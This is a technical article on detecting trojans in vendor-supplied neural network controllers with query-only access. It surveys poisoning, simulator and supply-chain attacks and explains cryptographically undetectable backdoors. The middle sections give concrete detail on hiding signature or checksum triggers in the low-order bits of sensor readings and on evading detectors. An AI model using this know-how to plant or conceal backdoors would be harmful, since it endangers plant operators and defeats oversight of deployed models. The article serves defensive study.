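# Detecting trojans in vendor-supplied controllers with only black-box query access

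## Learned plant controllers, hidden triggers and kinds of access

A plant controller is a device or program that reads sensors and computes a command for an actuator, such as a pump, valve or heater, at fixed intervals. In most plants, an engineer wrote the rule for computing the command. A learned controller gets its rule from training. The rule is usually a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, a computer has adjusted until the outputs met some goal. An operator who buys a learned controller may be unable to see its weights or the data used to train it. Such a controller could contain a trojan, a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input or sequence of inputs, called the trigger, activates it. Much of the literature calls this a backdoor.

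### From feedback laws to trained networks

Feedback means that the effect of each command comes back to the controller through the sensors. Take an invented pump station that lifts water into a tank. Its controller reads 50 sensors (levels, pressures, flows, motor currents, valve positions), each of which reports a 16-bit number, and once a second it sends out a single number, the speed of the pump. When the tank sits below its target level the pump speeds up, the level rises, and the next readings call for less speed. A conventional law for this job fits on one line:

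*u* = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂Σ*e*

*u* is the speed command, *e* is the difference between the target and measured levels, and the sum runs over past cycles. The engineer chooses the two gains, *K*₁ and *K*₂. Anyone with the formula can calculate the command for any history of readings and, given a simple enough model of the tank, prove that the level settles.

Developers commonly train a network to replace such a law in one of two ways. In imitation, the developer records an existing controller at work and trains the network to reproduce its commands. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a simulated plant, a scoring rule rewards good outcomes, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward.

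In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) trained a four-layer network to imitate a hand-written, two-gain law for steering a two-wheeled robot. They used the law to steer the robot towards 200 random targets and trained the network on about 100,000 logged rows of positions, goals and wheel speeds. On a test path, the network's accumulated tracking error was 57.84, about 5.5% higher than the original law's 54.82.

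The layer sizes imply that the network has roughly 100,000 weights, too many for an engineer to read the way they would read the two gains in the old control law. Its 5.5% error shows that even an imitation without a trojan departs slightly from the controller it copies. An operator who compares a supplied network with a reference controller, a trusted controller for the same task, should therefore expect some disagreement even when nothing is wrong.

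### Trojans, training errors and adversarial examples

The US standards institute NIST has published a glossary of the field. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define a trojan as a malicious modification that is hard to detect and that changes what the system does when an attacker gives a signal. They add that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, since a common one would spoil ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, put the idea into a formula for control laws, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls policies. Write *x* for the input and *T* for the set of triggering inputs. The trojaned policy is then

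π(*x*) = π_normal(*x*) if *x* lies outside *T*, and π_fail(*x*) if *x* lies inside *T*.

For the pump station, *T* might contain one odd combination of two pressure readings, or a pattern over time, such as a target level that rises and falls in a set rhythm for several minutes. Chen and colleagues stress the second kind of trigger, which can last tens or hundreds of time steps. If the controller keeps memory between cycles, *x* has to represent the whole history of readings.

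The input space has plenty of room for *T*. Fifty 16-bit readings make 800 bits, so the station's controller has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible inputs in each cycle, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰. At one cycle a second, it receives at most 31.5 million of them in a year. Any controller, trojaned or not, will never receive almost all of its possible inputs during its working life.

Training errors and adversarial examples can both look like trojans from outside. A training error is unintended. For example, the training data may have held few cases of low suction pressure together with a full tank, so the network gives a poor command in that state. An adversarial example is an input that someone finds after training, often by making a small, calculated change to an ordinary one, and that causes a network nobody tampered with to give a wrong output. Both differ from a trojan in how the bad behaviour got there, but in all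 three cases the operator observes an input and a bad command.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year trojan detection programme called TrojAI, for which the test team trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with trojans. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call false positives a major issue throughout, because detectors kept reacting to ordinary misclassification. The test team tried to keep trojans distinct from ordinary errors by training networks to high accuracy and hardening them against adversarial examples, but the problem persisted. Researchers in the programme also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a network learns from its data without anyone planting them, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker could potentially exploit these just like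 planted triggers.

Even full access to the training data would not settle whether a bad response was planted. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless one makes further assumptions about the attack. An operator who finds a bad response by testing therefore knows that the controller is faulty, but not whether someone planted the fault. The tank overflows either way, but the difference matters a great deal for a claim against the vendor. A badly trained controller with no trojan is also a likely source of false alarms, a term that covers both a clean controller reported as trojaned and an ordinary input reported as a trigger.

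### Who could plant one

The supplier has every means to plant a trojan. TrojAI's threat model assumes that an outside party develops the network and the buyer's procurement staff have to validate it. A single insider at the supplier could also plant one, since insiders already have valid credentials and know the systems. Reese and colleagues mention press reports that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code, though little else about the allegation is public.

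Vendors also have their own suppliers. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) traces a learned policy from public code and ready-made components to the packaged product, and demonstrates two attacks on six Atari games. One corrupts a software component used in training, so every retraining with that component reinserts the trojan. The other alters the weights of a trained network and needs no training data. Younesi and colleagues also assume that the trojan enters their robot after training, through the supply chain or a software update.

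A trojan can also enter through the training simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulator's maker can implant one without altering or even observing the developer's rewards. The paper also reports the first trojan in a reinforcement-learning policy to carry over from simulation to physical hardware. A small wheeled robot crossed an intersection safely in normal runs but accelerated into another vehicle when the trigger appeared. This matters for plants because a developer who uses reinforcement learning will usually train in a simulator, and may well have bought it.

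*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack in which everyone at the developer is honest. Developers often train a policy alongside ready-made agents from outside, such as simulated drivers that share the road with a self-driving car. The attacker supplies one of these agents. It makes only legitimate moves, and the attacker has no access to the trainee's weights, rewards or observations. According to the paper's abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, with 3% of the training data corrupted, the trigger worked at a peak rate above 90% and cut the trainee's total reward per game by 80%.

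Liu and colleagues tested twelve combinations of game, training method and network type at the 3% level. Success rates ranged from 31.4% to 91.3%, with a median of about 51%, and only one combination passed 90%. Networks that carry memory from step to step were more vulnerable than networks without it in all six matched pairs. The damage also depended on how often the attacker made trigger moves. In the most vulnerable combination, which used a boxing game, the victim's average return fell from 82.6 to 75.1 when trigger moves took up 5% of the time steps, and to 13.1 when they took up 30%.

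The attack was not always hidden, either. In one version of the game Pong, the poisoned player scored 15.3 with no trigger present, compared with 18.9 for a player trained without the attack. A developer might notice this gap by comparing clean runs, which a buyer with only the delivered controller would not have. Further training against honest opponents weakened the attack only somewhat. In the game Surround, 128,000 extra steps reduced its success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%.

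These are video games in which the trigger is something an opponent does, and a pump station has no opponent. The nearest equivalent might be a purchased model of a neighbouring station inside the training simulator, which Liu and colleagues did not test, so their percentages should not be applied to plants. A supplier of plant controllers can likewise declare in good faith that it inserted no trojan and be wrong.

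Reese and colleagues state that hidden triggers are not currently being seen outside the laboratory, and that trials of TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. This is some reassurance about public models, but much weaker evidence about sealed industrial controllers, which vendors do not normally post in those repositories.

### The ladder of access

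An operator's access to a controller limits what they can find out about it. In a query, the operator gives the controller one input and reads the output, with no plant in the loop. A rollout is one simulated run in which the controller's commands change the plant's state, and the new state becomes the next input. Query-only (black-box) access allows both queries and rollouts, but the operator can't see weights, internal activations, gradients or training data. Weight (white-box) access means the operator has the network's architecture and parameters. There are finer levels of access between and around these two, set out here for the pump station.

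| Access | What the operator can do | Questions it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Watching normal operation | Record readings and commands as they occur | Has any command so far been out of range or out of character? |
| Rollouts in the operator's simulator | Choose starting levels, targets, disturbances and equipment faults | Does any situation tried end in an overflow or a dry pump? Would the reference controller have done better? |
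| Free queries | Present any combination of the 50 readings | What is the command for exactly this input? Does it jump between neighbouring inputs? |
| Queries with reset and full-precision output | Put the controller back into a known internal state before each query and read every digit | Does the same input always give the same command? Did the input cause a change, or the history before it? |
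| Weights | Compute gradients and activations; copy and modify the network | Which input would push the command furthest from normal? Do the weights resemble those of clean networks? |
| Training data and process | Inspect data, code, simulators and outside components; repeat the training | Where could someone have tampered? Does a controller rebuilt from trusted parts behave the same way? |

Rollouts and free queries can miss different triggers. A rollout reaches only states the simulated station can enter, so it would never include a trigger made of physically impossible readings, which an attacker could produce by forging a sensor signal. Free queries can include impossible readings, but they miss a trigger spread over several minutes unless the operator sends whole sequences. Chen and colleagues assume the defender can use both methods, with query access to the policy and a simulator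 or digital twin (a running software copy of the physical system). They regard this as realistic because stress-testing in simulation is already standard practice in safety-critical fields.

What a test can establish depends on whether the operator can reset the controller and how precisely it reports its output. If a controller with memory cannot be reset, its thousandth answer may depend on the 999 strange inputs before it. If the controller rounds pump speed to a whole percent, it has only 101 possible outputs, and the rounding hides small deviations. With reset and full precision, the operator can estimate how steeply the command responds to each sensor by changing one reading at a time. This takes 51 queries at any one operating point, one for the baseline and one for each of the 50 sensors. An operator who has the weights can compute all 50 slopes exactly with a single backward calculation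 through the network.

Papers on AI auditing classify kinds of access slightly differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as access to weights, activations and gradients. It puts code, documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results in a separate category, outside-the-box access, and concludes that both kinds allow substantially more scrutiny than queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as white-box. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. A vendor who wants to protect a design therefore has a reason to allow only queries.

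The same paper argues that black-box access should be the minimum, partly because the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. For a plant controller, that guarantee covers only the inputs tested, from the internal states in which they were tested, and holds only if the installed controller runs the same software as the tested one.

Query-only access also rules out most existing tools. Six of the nine defences that Chen and colleagues compare need the model's parameters, and one of the other three needs clean data.

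### Three detection tasks

Researchers use "detection" for at least three tasks. One is deciding whether a controller is trojaned, which produces a yes, a no or a score for the whole controller. In TrojAI's detection rounds, a program received a network and returned a judgement of this kind. An operator can receive a correct judgement and still not know what would trigger the trojan.

Recovering a working trigger is more demanding than producing a score, because it requires an input or sequence that the operator can replay to make the controller misbehave. A recovered trigger is much better evidence than a score because the vendor can repeat the test, but it does not prove intent. Chen and colleagues count any sequence that leads to low returns as a valid trigger, so an unintentional weakness would qualify. Failure to recover a trigger is weak evidence that the controller is clean, unless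 the search covered most of the places where a trigger could be.

Run-time screening checks each input or command while the controller is in service, to flag triggered inputs. Some methods compare inputs with triggers recovered by an earlier search, while others look for anything unusual and need no known trigger. A test before installation that wrongly rejects one clean controller in a thousand would seldom trouble an operator who buys a few a year. But the pump station's run-time screen makes 86,400 checks a day, so one false alarm per thousand checks would interrupt the staff about 86 times daily.

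## Proofs that queries cannot rule out every trojan

Some trojans would stay undetected even if an operator ran more queries and rollouts or chose them more cleverly. The proof comes from cryptography and depends on an exact definition of what it means for a tester to fail.

### What undetectable means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest supplier, who runs an agreed training procedure and delivers a model *h*, with a malicious one, who delivers a model *h*′ and keeps a secret backdoor key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an ordinary input so that *h*′ gives an output they choose.

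A tester *A* gets query-only access to one of the two models. It can choose each query in the light of all earlier answers, and at the end it gives a verdict. The trojan is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

|Pr[*A* reports a trojan in *h*′] − Pr[*A* reports a trojan in *h*]| is negligible in *n*.

The attacker sets the security parameter *n*, which determines how long the secret is. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. "Negligible" means that, as *n* grows, the difference eventually falls below 1/*n*^*k* for every fixed *k*. So an efficient tester that wrongly reports a trojan in 5% of honest models will also report one in almost exactly 5% of trojaned models, and its verdict will not help distinguish the two.

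The definition covers rollouts as well as single queries. A plant simulator is a program that computes the controller's next input from its last command, so a tester with a simulator attached is still an efficient program that sends queries.

The comparison is with honest training, which may itself produce a poor controller. If the agreed procedure produces a network that mishandles low suction pressure, tests can find that fault in both *h* and *h*′. The trojan adds nothing else that a tester could find.

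Most of the paper is about classifiers, such as a bank's program for approving loans, but the definition also has a version for models that output any number between −1 and 1. In that version, the attacker must be able to push the output close to whichever end they choose. For the pump station, −1 could mean a stopped pump and 1 could mean full speed.

### From a checksum to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple trojan. The attacker takes a trained network, divides its inputs into *n* groups, and draws a secret pattern of *n* random bits, one for each group. The attacker then adds a small circuit that checks whether the number of non-negative inputs in each group is odd or even. If all *n* results match the secret pattern, the circuit replaces the network's output with one determined by the sign of a designated input. Otherwise the network's output is unchanged.

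Any given input matches in each group with probability 1/2, so it matches in all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For *n* = 2,048, the paper's example, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹⁷. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one value per group.

Pressures and water levels are rarely negative, so an attacker at the pump station would use another yes-or-no property, such as whether the last binary digit of a reading is 1. Using one such digit from each of the 50 readings gives *n* = 50, so each query has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of triggering the trojan.

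Choosing queries cleverly does not improve these odds. Until a query matches the pattern, every answer is exactly what the clean network would have given, so the answers carry no information about the pattern. A tester who makes *q* queries therefore succeeds with probability at most *q* × 2⁻ⁿ, however much computing power they have. This bound does not depend on any unproved assumption. The checksum is therefore enough to hide a trojan from a tester who can only make queries.

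The checksum has two weaknesses in other settings, though. Someone who can look inside the network can read off the pattern, and someone who has collected enough triggered inputs can work out the pattern and make new triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a digital signature, which removes the second weakness and part of the first.

A signature scheme consists of three programs. The first generates a secret signing key and a matching verification key that may be public. The second uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits specific to one message. The third uses the verification key to check whether a signature is valid for a message. In a secure scheme, nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a new valid signature, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their choice.

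The trojaned model splits each input into three parts: most of the data *w*, a single bit *y*, and a block of bits *σ* as long as a signature. It then computes

*h*′(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)ʸ if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

To trigger the trojan, the attacker sets *y* to 0 for full speed or 1 for a stop, signs *w* and *y* together, and writes the signature into *σ*. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits, where *n* is now the length of the signature. The formula assumes binary inputs, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that it also works for real-valued inputs, for example by using the sign of each value as one bit.

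The proof relies on the fact that *h* and *h*′ agree on every input without a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which they differ would have forged a signature. If an efficient tester could do that with more than negligible probability, the signature scheme would not be secure, which contradicts the assumption. So no efficient tester can tell the answers of *h*′ from those of *h*.

Comparing the supplied controller with a reference controller is therefore unlikely to reveal the trojan. Even an operator who could query both the supplied controller and *h*, the network the vendor trained before adding the trojan, would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which they differ. Better training methods do not help either, because the construction works for every training procedure, including those that harden a network against adversarial examples.

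After an incident, the operator can replay the triggered input and show the vendor the result, provided the plant's log recorded that input exactly. If the trojan has the property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, the recording does not help anyone find further triggers. The checksum trojan lacks this property.

Someone who has the weights may well notice the verification routine, but they still cannot feasibly compute an input that triggers it. Making a trojan undetectable to testers who have the weights is harder, and has been proved possible only for restricted types of network, most recently in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

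### How much of this fits a pump station

The signature construction needs an input of more than *n* + 1 bits, and the pump station's controller receives 800 bits per cycle. Whether a signature fits depends on the scheme. It would not fit with ML-DSA, the US standard built to withstand quantum computers. Open Quantum Safe's *ML-DSA* data sheet lists 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits) for a signature at the smallest setting, about 24 times what the controller receives in one cycle. Some other schemes have much shorter signatures.

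| Hidden condition | Secret or signature bits | Fits into one 800-bit cycle? | Time to send through a single 16-bit value, once a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum with 128 secret bits | 128 | Yes | 8 seconds |
| Ed25519 signature (256-bit elliptic curve) | 512 | Yes | 32 seconds |
| UOV signature (candidate for a US standard) | 768 | Barely | 48 seconds |
| SQIsign signature (candidate for a US standard) | 1,184 | No | 74 seconds |
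| ML-DSA signature, smallest setting | 19,360 | No | 20 minutes |

An Ed25519 signature would fit into the lowest 11 bits of each of the 50 readings. Writing it there would change each reading by at most 3.1% of its range, which is 31 cm in a tank 10 metres deep. A UOV signature would leave only 31 of the 800 bits free. Since signatures look like random numbers, nearly every reading would be nonsense, and a crude plausibility check at the controller's input would probably catch this.

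The checksum needs far less room than a signature. Its 128 bits fit into the lowest three bits of the readings, and changing those bits shifts the tank level reading by about a millimetre. The length of signatures therefore does little to protect an operator who can only query the controller. It limits an attacker who also wants the trigger to survive code inspection or the capture of a few examples.

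The attacker must also be able to set the bits. In the bank loan example this is easy, because applicants fill in their own forms and can adjust the last digits of the amount they ask for. At a pump station the numbers come from instruments, and nobody can control the last digit of a pressure reading by disturbing the water. The attacker therefore has to change the numbers after measurement, in a sensor's software or on the network.

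An attacker who can rewrite all 50 readings hardly needs a trojan, because they can report an empty tank and an honest controller will pump until the tank overflows. A trojan is more useful to an attacker who controls only one harmless-looking value, such as a target level that a dispatch centre sends over the network, if the controller has enough memory to collect a signature piece by piece. The last column of the table shows how long this would take. If the attacker changes only the lowest four bits of the target, so that it barely seems to move, sending a signature takes four times as long, or about 81 minutes for ML-DSA.

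An operator can shrink this channel. The interface between the sensors and the controller usually belongs to the plant, and it can round each reading to, say, 8 bits before passing it on. In the 10-metre tank, this increases the step size from 0.15 mm to about 4 cm. The controller then receives 400 bits per cycle, too few for an Ed25519 signature, and a checksum on the last digits of the original readings stops working because those digits no longer arrive.

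Rounding is a limited defence because an attacker who expects it can put the signature in the remaining digits (which requires larger changes to the readings) or spread the signature over two cycles. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that error-correcting codes, which store information redundantly, would let a signature trigger survive disturbances that are small compared with *n*.

Rounding does nothing against a coarse trigger, such as one that fires when suction pressure is high, the tank is nearly empty and a certain valve is closed. Rounding merges readings that are close together, and this trigger does not depend on small differences between readings. Rounding strong enough to blur the trigger would also leave the controller unable to distinguish a full tank from an empty one. But a coarse trigger covers a much larger part of the input space than a signature does, so ordinary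 tests are more likely to hit it.

The theorem also assumes that the tester has bounded computing power. A tester with unlimited time could find every trigger that fits into one cycle by trying all 2⁸⁰⁰ inputs, but no operator can come close to doing this.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and include ML-DSA.

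An advisory that the US National Security Agency published on 2 December tells network owners to look for several kinds of elliptic curve but does not list the older RSA method among the problems. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had already inferred from this wording, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than people thought. The agencies have not confirmed this. If the inference is right, it affects the 512-bit signatures in the table.

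The theorem needs only that some secure signature scheme exists. Cryptographers have proved that one exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the existence of one-way functions as the minimal cryptographic assumption.

Many practical schemes also remain. In a May 2026 report on new signature schemes, NIST (2026) lists existing standards based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and hash functions, plus nine further candidates, several of which use unrelated mathematics. In a 3 December statement, NIST (2026) wrote that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

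Shafi Goldwasser, the first author of the trojan theorem, took the same view a day later. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) says that the mathematical foundations are not crumbling, and distinguishes the undisclosed weaknesses from a result on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November. That result is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices that would need astronomical resources to threaten deployed systems. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but agrees with NIST on this point.

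An attacker who gives up elliptic curves may need a longer signature, and therefore more input bits or more time. Attacks on elliptic curves help a query-only operator even less than this suggests, because they compute the signing key from the verification key, which is sealed inside the controller. Until a trigger fires, the controller's answers reveal nothing about the verification key.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

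Goldwasser and colleagues construct one trojan that defeats every efficient tester. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) instead examines whether a single detector can work against every attacker. Its answer is statistical, so it does not depend on computing power.

In this model, the attacker can tamper only with training data. A share *γ* of the *N* training examples comes from the attacker's distribution and the rest from the clean one. The developer then trains the network in a standard way. The detector receives the network's parameters and some additional clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker interfered. Guessing at random gives an error probability of 1/2.

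The result depends on the size of the alphabet, |𝒳|, which is the number of different training examples that could possibly occur. If the alphabet is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error probability below 1/2 across all combinations of clean data and attack. For a large finite alphabet, a detector that guarantees an error probability of at most *α* can exist only if the training set has at least about

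√(*β* |𝒳| ln(1/2*α*))

examples. The constant *β* limits how far the attacker's distribution may overlap with the clean one. At *β* = 0 they have nothing in common, and at *β* = 1 they may be identical.

The square root arises as it does in the birthday problem, and a simple case makes it plausible. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over the whole alphabet, and the attacker draws examples evenly from a secretly chosen thousandth of it. The two distributions are very different, but a detector cannot tell them apart from *N* distinct examples, because any such set is as likely under one distribution as under the other. Only repeated examples would reveal the attacker, and these become likely once *N* is around the square root of the size of the secret subset.

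Pichler and colleagues calculate the bound for well-known datasets, with an error probability of 10% and *β* = 0.001. The training set would need at least 10⁹⁴² examples for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 10⁹ for Adult, a table of census records. Only Iris, a table of 150 flower measurements, has a bound low enough to meet, at about 60. The same formula gives roughly 10¹¹⁹ for the pump station, counting the 2⁸⁰⁰ possible sets of readings but not the commands.

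The theorem applies even to a detector that receives the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly. An operator who can only query the controller has much less information. Anyone with the parameters can compute the answer to any query, so if they cannot detect a trojan, neither can the operator.

However, the theorem is about detectors that must work against every attacker and on every possible kind of clean data, which is a very demanding standard. In the birthday example, clean readings can be any combination of numbers, whereas at a real pump station the level changes slowly, and flow and motor current rise together when the pump speeds up. An operator who knows this can rule out most of the cases that make universal detection impossible.

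An attack that evades one detector may be caught by another. Pichler and colleagues describe a detector that reduces every training example to one weighted sum and uses a standard test to check whether the sums follow the clean distribution. An attacker who knows the weights can flip the labels of some examples and shift the data points so that the distribution of the sums stays the same. When Pichler and colleagues replaced half of a set of 150 examples this way, the trained classifier's decisions changed, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24, far above any usual threshold for an alarm. A detector with different weights might have caught the attack. They conclude that one should assume the attacker knows the detector and can adapt to it.

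They also prove a positive result. A detector with error probability *α* exists whenever

*α* > 2|𝒳| exp(−2*N* *γ*²(1 − *β*)² / |𝒳|²).

This is useful only for tiny alphabets. A much simpler pump controller might have three float switches and one pump, each either on or off, which gives 16 possible training examples. If the attacker supplied 5% of the training set, *β* is again 0.001 and the tolerated error is 10%, the formula requires about 296,000 independent examples.

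The guarantee holds for a detector that has the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly, but not for someone who can only send queries. If this controller has no memory, the operator would not need the guarantee, because they can try all eight combinations of switch positions.

Pichler and colleagues write that their work does not rule out detection in specific scenarios, and they point to published methods that have succeeded. They add that almost all the defences they looked at had been evaluated only on trojaned models, with no false alarm rates for clean ones, which makes some of that success hard to judge. They advise building detectors on stated assumptions about the attack or the data. For the pump station, one could assume that the trigger involves at most three readings, or that it lasts less than five minutes. Finding no trojan under such an assumption is informative,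 provided the test report states the assumption.

### Which attackers could use a signature

An attacker who can only influence training probably cannot plant a signature trigger. Verifying a signature takes exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that neural networks trained on noisy data do not easily express such operations. Someone who supplies a corrupted simulator or a few poisoned examples has to use a trigger the network can learn, which is likely to be simpler.

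The vendor, an insider or someone who tampers with an update has no such difficulty. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the construction to image classifiers by placing a signature-checking circuit beside the network, with a switch that selects which output to use. Anyone who opened up the product would see the extra circuit, but a buyer who can only query a sealed controller cannot even confirm that everything inside is a neural network. The attacker could therefore write the check as a few lines of ordinary program code.

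Nobody knows how many attackers would use cryptography to hide a trojan. Reese and colleagues report no hidden triggers of any kind outside the laboratory, so there are no recorded attacks from which to estimate the number. An attacker who expects only a routine acceptance test has little reason to use cryptography, because a trigger based on an unusual combination of readings would probably go undetected.

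An operator may be able to make a trojan harmless even if no test can find it. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of each input, which doesn't require knowing whether the model is trojaned.

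## How many tests it takes to hit a trigger

An operator can hit a trigger by luck if it is simple enough, such as a particular combination of three readings. The number of tests needed depends mainly on the trigger probability, which is the chance that a single test activates the trojan.

### The 3/*p* rule

Call the trigger probability *p*, and suppose the operator draws *N* tests independently from the same test distribution, the rule for choosing inputs. A single test misses the trigger with probability 1 − *p*, so all *N* tests miss it with probability

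(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the probability that all *N* tests miss, (1 − *p*)ᴺ, must be at most 0.05, so *N* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p* this is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. A trigger with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per test takes 2,995 tests. A 99% chance of a hit takes about 4.6/*p* tests.

If *N* tests all come back clean, the operator can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*N*, since a larger *p* would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time. This is different from being 95% sure that the controller is clean, because a trojan with a trigger probability of one in a million would go undetected in 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time.

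The rule assumes that the operator recognises every bad command. If the operator recognises only half of the triggered outputs, the number of tests needed doubles.

*p* also depends on the test distribution, not only on the trojan. Suppose the pump station's trojan fires whenever suction pressure exceeds 6 bar. If the operator draws pressures evenly between 0 and 10 bar, 40% of the tests will trigger it, but none will if the operator replays last year's logs, in which the pressure stayed between 2 and 4 bar. Three thousand clean tests from the logs show that ordinary operation would rarely activate a trojan, but an attacker who can forge a pressure reading could still trigger one.

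An operator who can't decide between two distributions can draw half the tests from each. The chance that a test hits the trigger is then at least half of what it would be under the better distribution alone, so the operator needs at most twice as many tests.

### A robot with a trigger at its charging station

The wheeled robot of Younesi and colleagues is a convenient test case because its controller has only five inputs: the robot's x and y position, its heading, and the x and y position of its goal. The trojan is a small second network that multiplies both wheel speeds by *m*, which is normally close to 1. Inside a 20 by 20 cm square, *m* drops to about 0 in one version, which stops the robot, and rises to 10 in the other.

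If the robot works on a 400 by 400 cm floor, the square covers 1/400 of it. An operator who queries the controller at random positions then needs about 1,200 queries for a 95% chance of landing in the square, which takes about 20 minutes at one query per second.

Younesi and colleagues note that a trigger could also depend on the robot's heading and goal. If the robot must also face within a particular 5-degree range, the probability of hitting the trigger falls to 1 in 28,800, and the operator needs about 86,000 queries, or 24 hours. If the goal must also lie in a particular 20 cm square, the operator needs 34.5 million queries, or 399 days. An attacker can easily add such conditions, and each one multiplies the number of queries needed.

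The published trigger, however, can be found in far fewer tests than any of these numbers. The square surrounds the charging station, where the robot goes whenever it needs to recharge, so a single rollout of its ordinary route, with its trip to the charger, reaches the trigger. *p* is therefore 1 for rollouts of the full route, compared with 1/400 for random queries.

Younesi and colleagues argue that when a robot stops beside its charger, the stop looks like an accidental malfunction. That may be true of a single stop in a shop, but an operator with a simulator can repeat the run, reproduce the stop, and see that the reference law drives on to the charger. To evade this test, the attacker would need to add a further condition that the ordinary route never meets.

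In the robot example, a test can also hit the trigger without the operator noticing. Under the original steering law, forward speed is 0.2 times the remaining distance straight ahead. With the goal 10 cm ahead, the normal command is 2 cm per second and the trojan's is about zero, a gap that an operator could mistake for imitation error. With the goal 3 metres ahead, the normal command is 60 cm per second. The operator should therefore query each position with a distant goal.

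This trojan is also slightly active outside its square. In the version that speeds the robot up, the multiplier was off by an average of 3.4% of its range outside the square. If the range runs from 1 to 10, that is an average error of about 0.3 where the multiplier should be exactly 1. Much of this error may come from the moments just before the robot enters the square. A trigger that a network learns from examples can have blurred edges, so tests can hit it over a somewhat larger area than its designer intended.

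### Triggers that depend on a few sensors

The range of each of the pump station's 50 sensors can be divided into 10 equal levels. A trigger might require three particular sensors to be at three particular levels, such as high suction pressure, a nearly empty tank and a closed valve. If the operator draws every reading at random, about one query in 1,000 will meet these conditions. About 3,000 queries, or 50 minutes of testing, give a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, whichever three sensors the attacker chose.

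This works only if the attacker chose the trigger without knowing the tests. An operator who uses one list of tests for every purchase may want the list to include every combination of levels for every three sensors, so that a supplier who obtains the list gains nothing from it. There are 19,600 ways to choose three sensors out of 50 and 1,000 ways to set their levels, so the list has to cover 19.6 million combinations.

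The union bound gives the number of random tests. It states that the chance of missing at least one combination is at most the sum of the chances of missing each one. For *k* sensors, *v* levels and triggers that involve *t* sensors, the sum is

C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ × (1 − 1/*v*ᵗ)ᴺ,

where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* sensors from *k*. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, use the same expression for the expected number of missed combinations. Setting it to 0.05 gives about 20,000 queries for three sensors and 33 million for six.

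| Sensors in the trigger | Possible combinations | Random queries to hit one trigger (95%) | Random queries to include every combination (95%) | Time for every combination, at one query per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122,500 | 299 | 1,464 | 24 minutes |
| 3 | 19.6 million | 2,995 | 19,800 | 5.5 hours |
| 4 | 2.3 billion | 30,000 | 246,000 | 2.8 days |
| 5 | 212 billion | 300,000 | 2.9 million | 34 days |
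| 6 | 15.9 trillion | 3.0 million | 33.4 million | 386 days |

For three-sensor triggers, covering all 19.6 million combinations takes only about 7 times as many queries as hitting a single trigger, because the number of queries depends on the number of combinations only through its logarithm. Adding a sensor to the trigger has a larger effect, multiplying the number of queries by more than 10.

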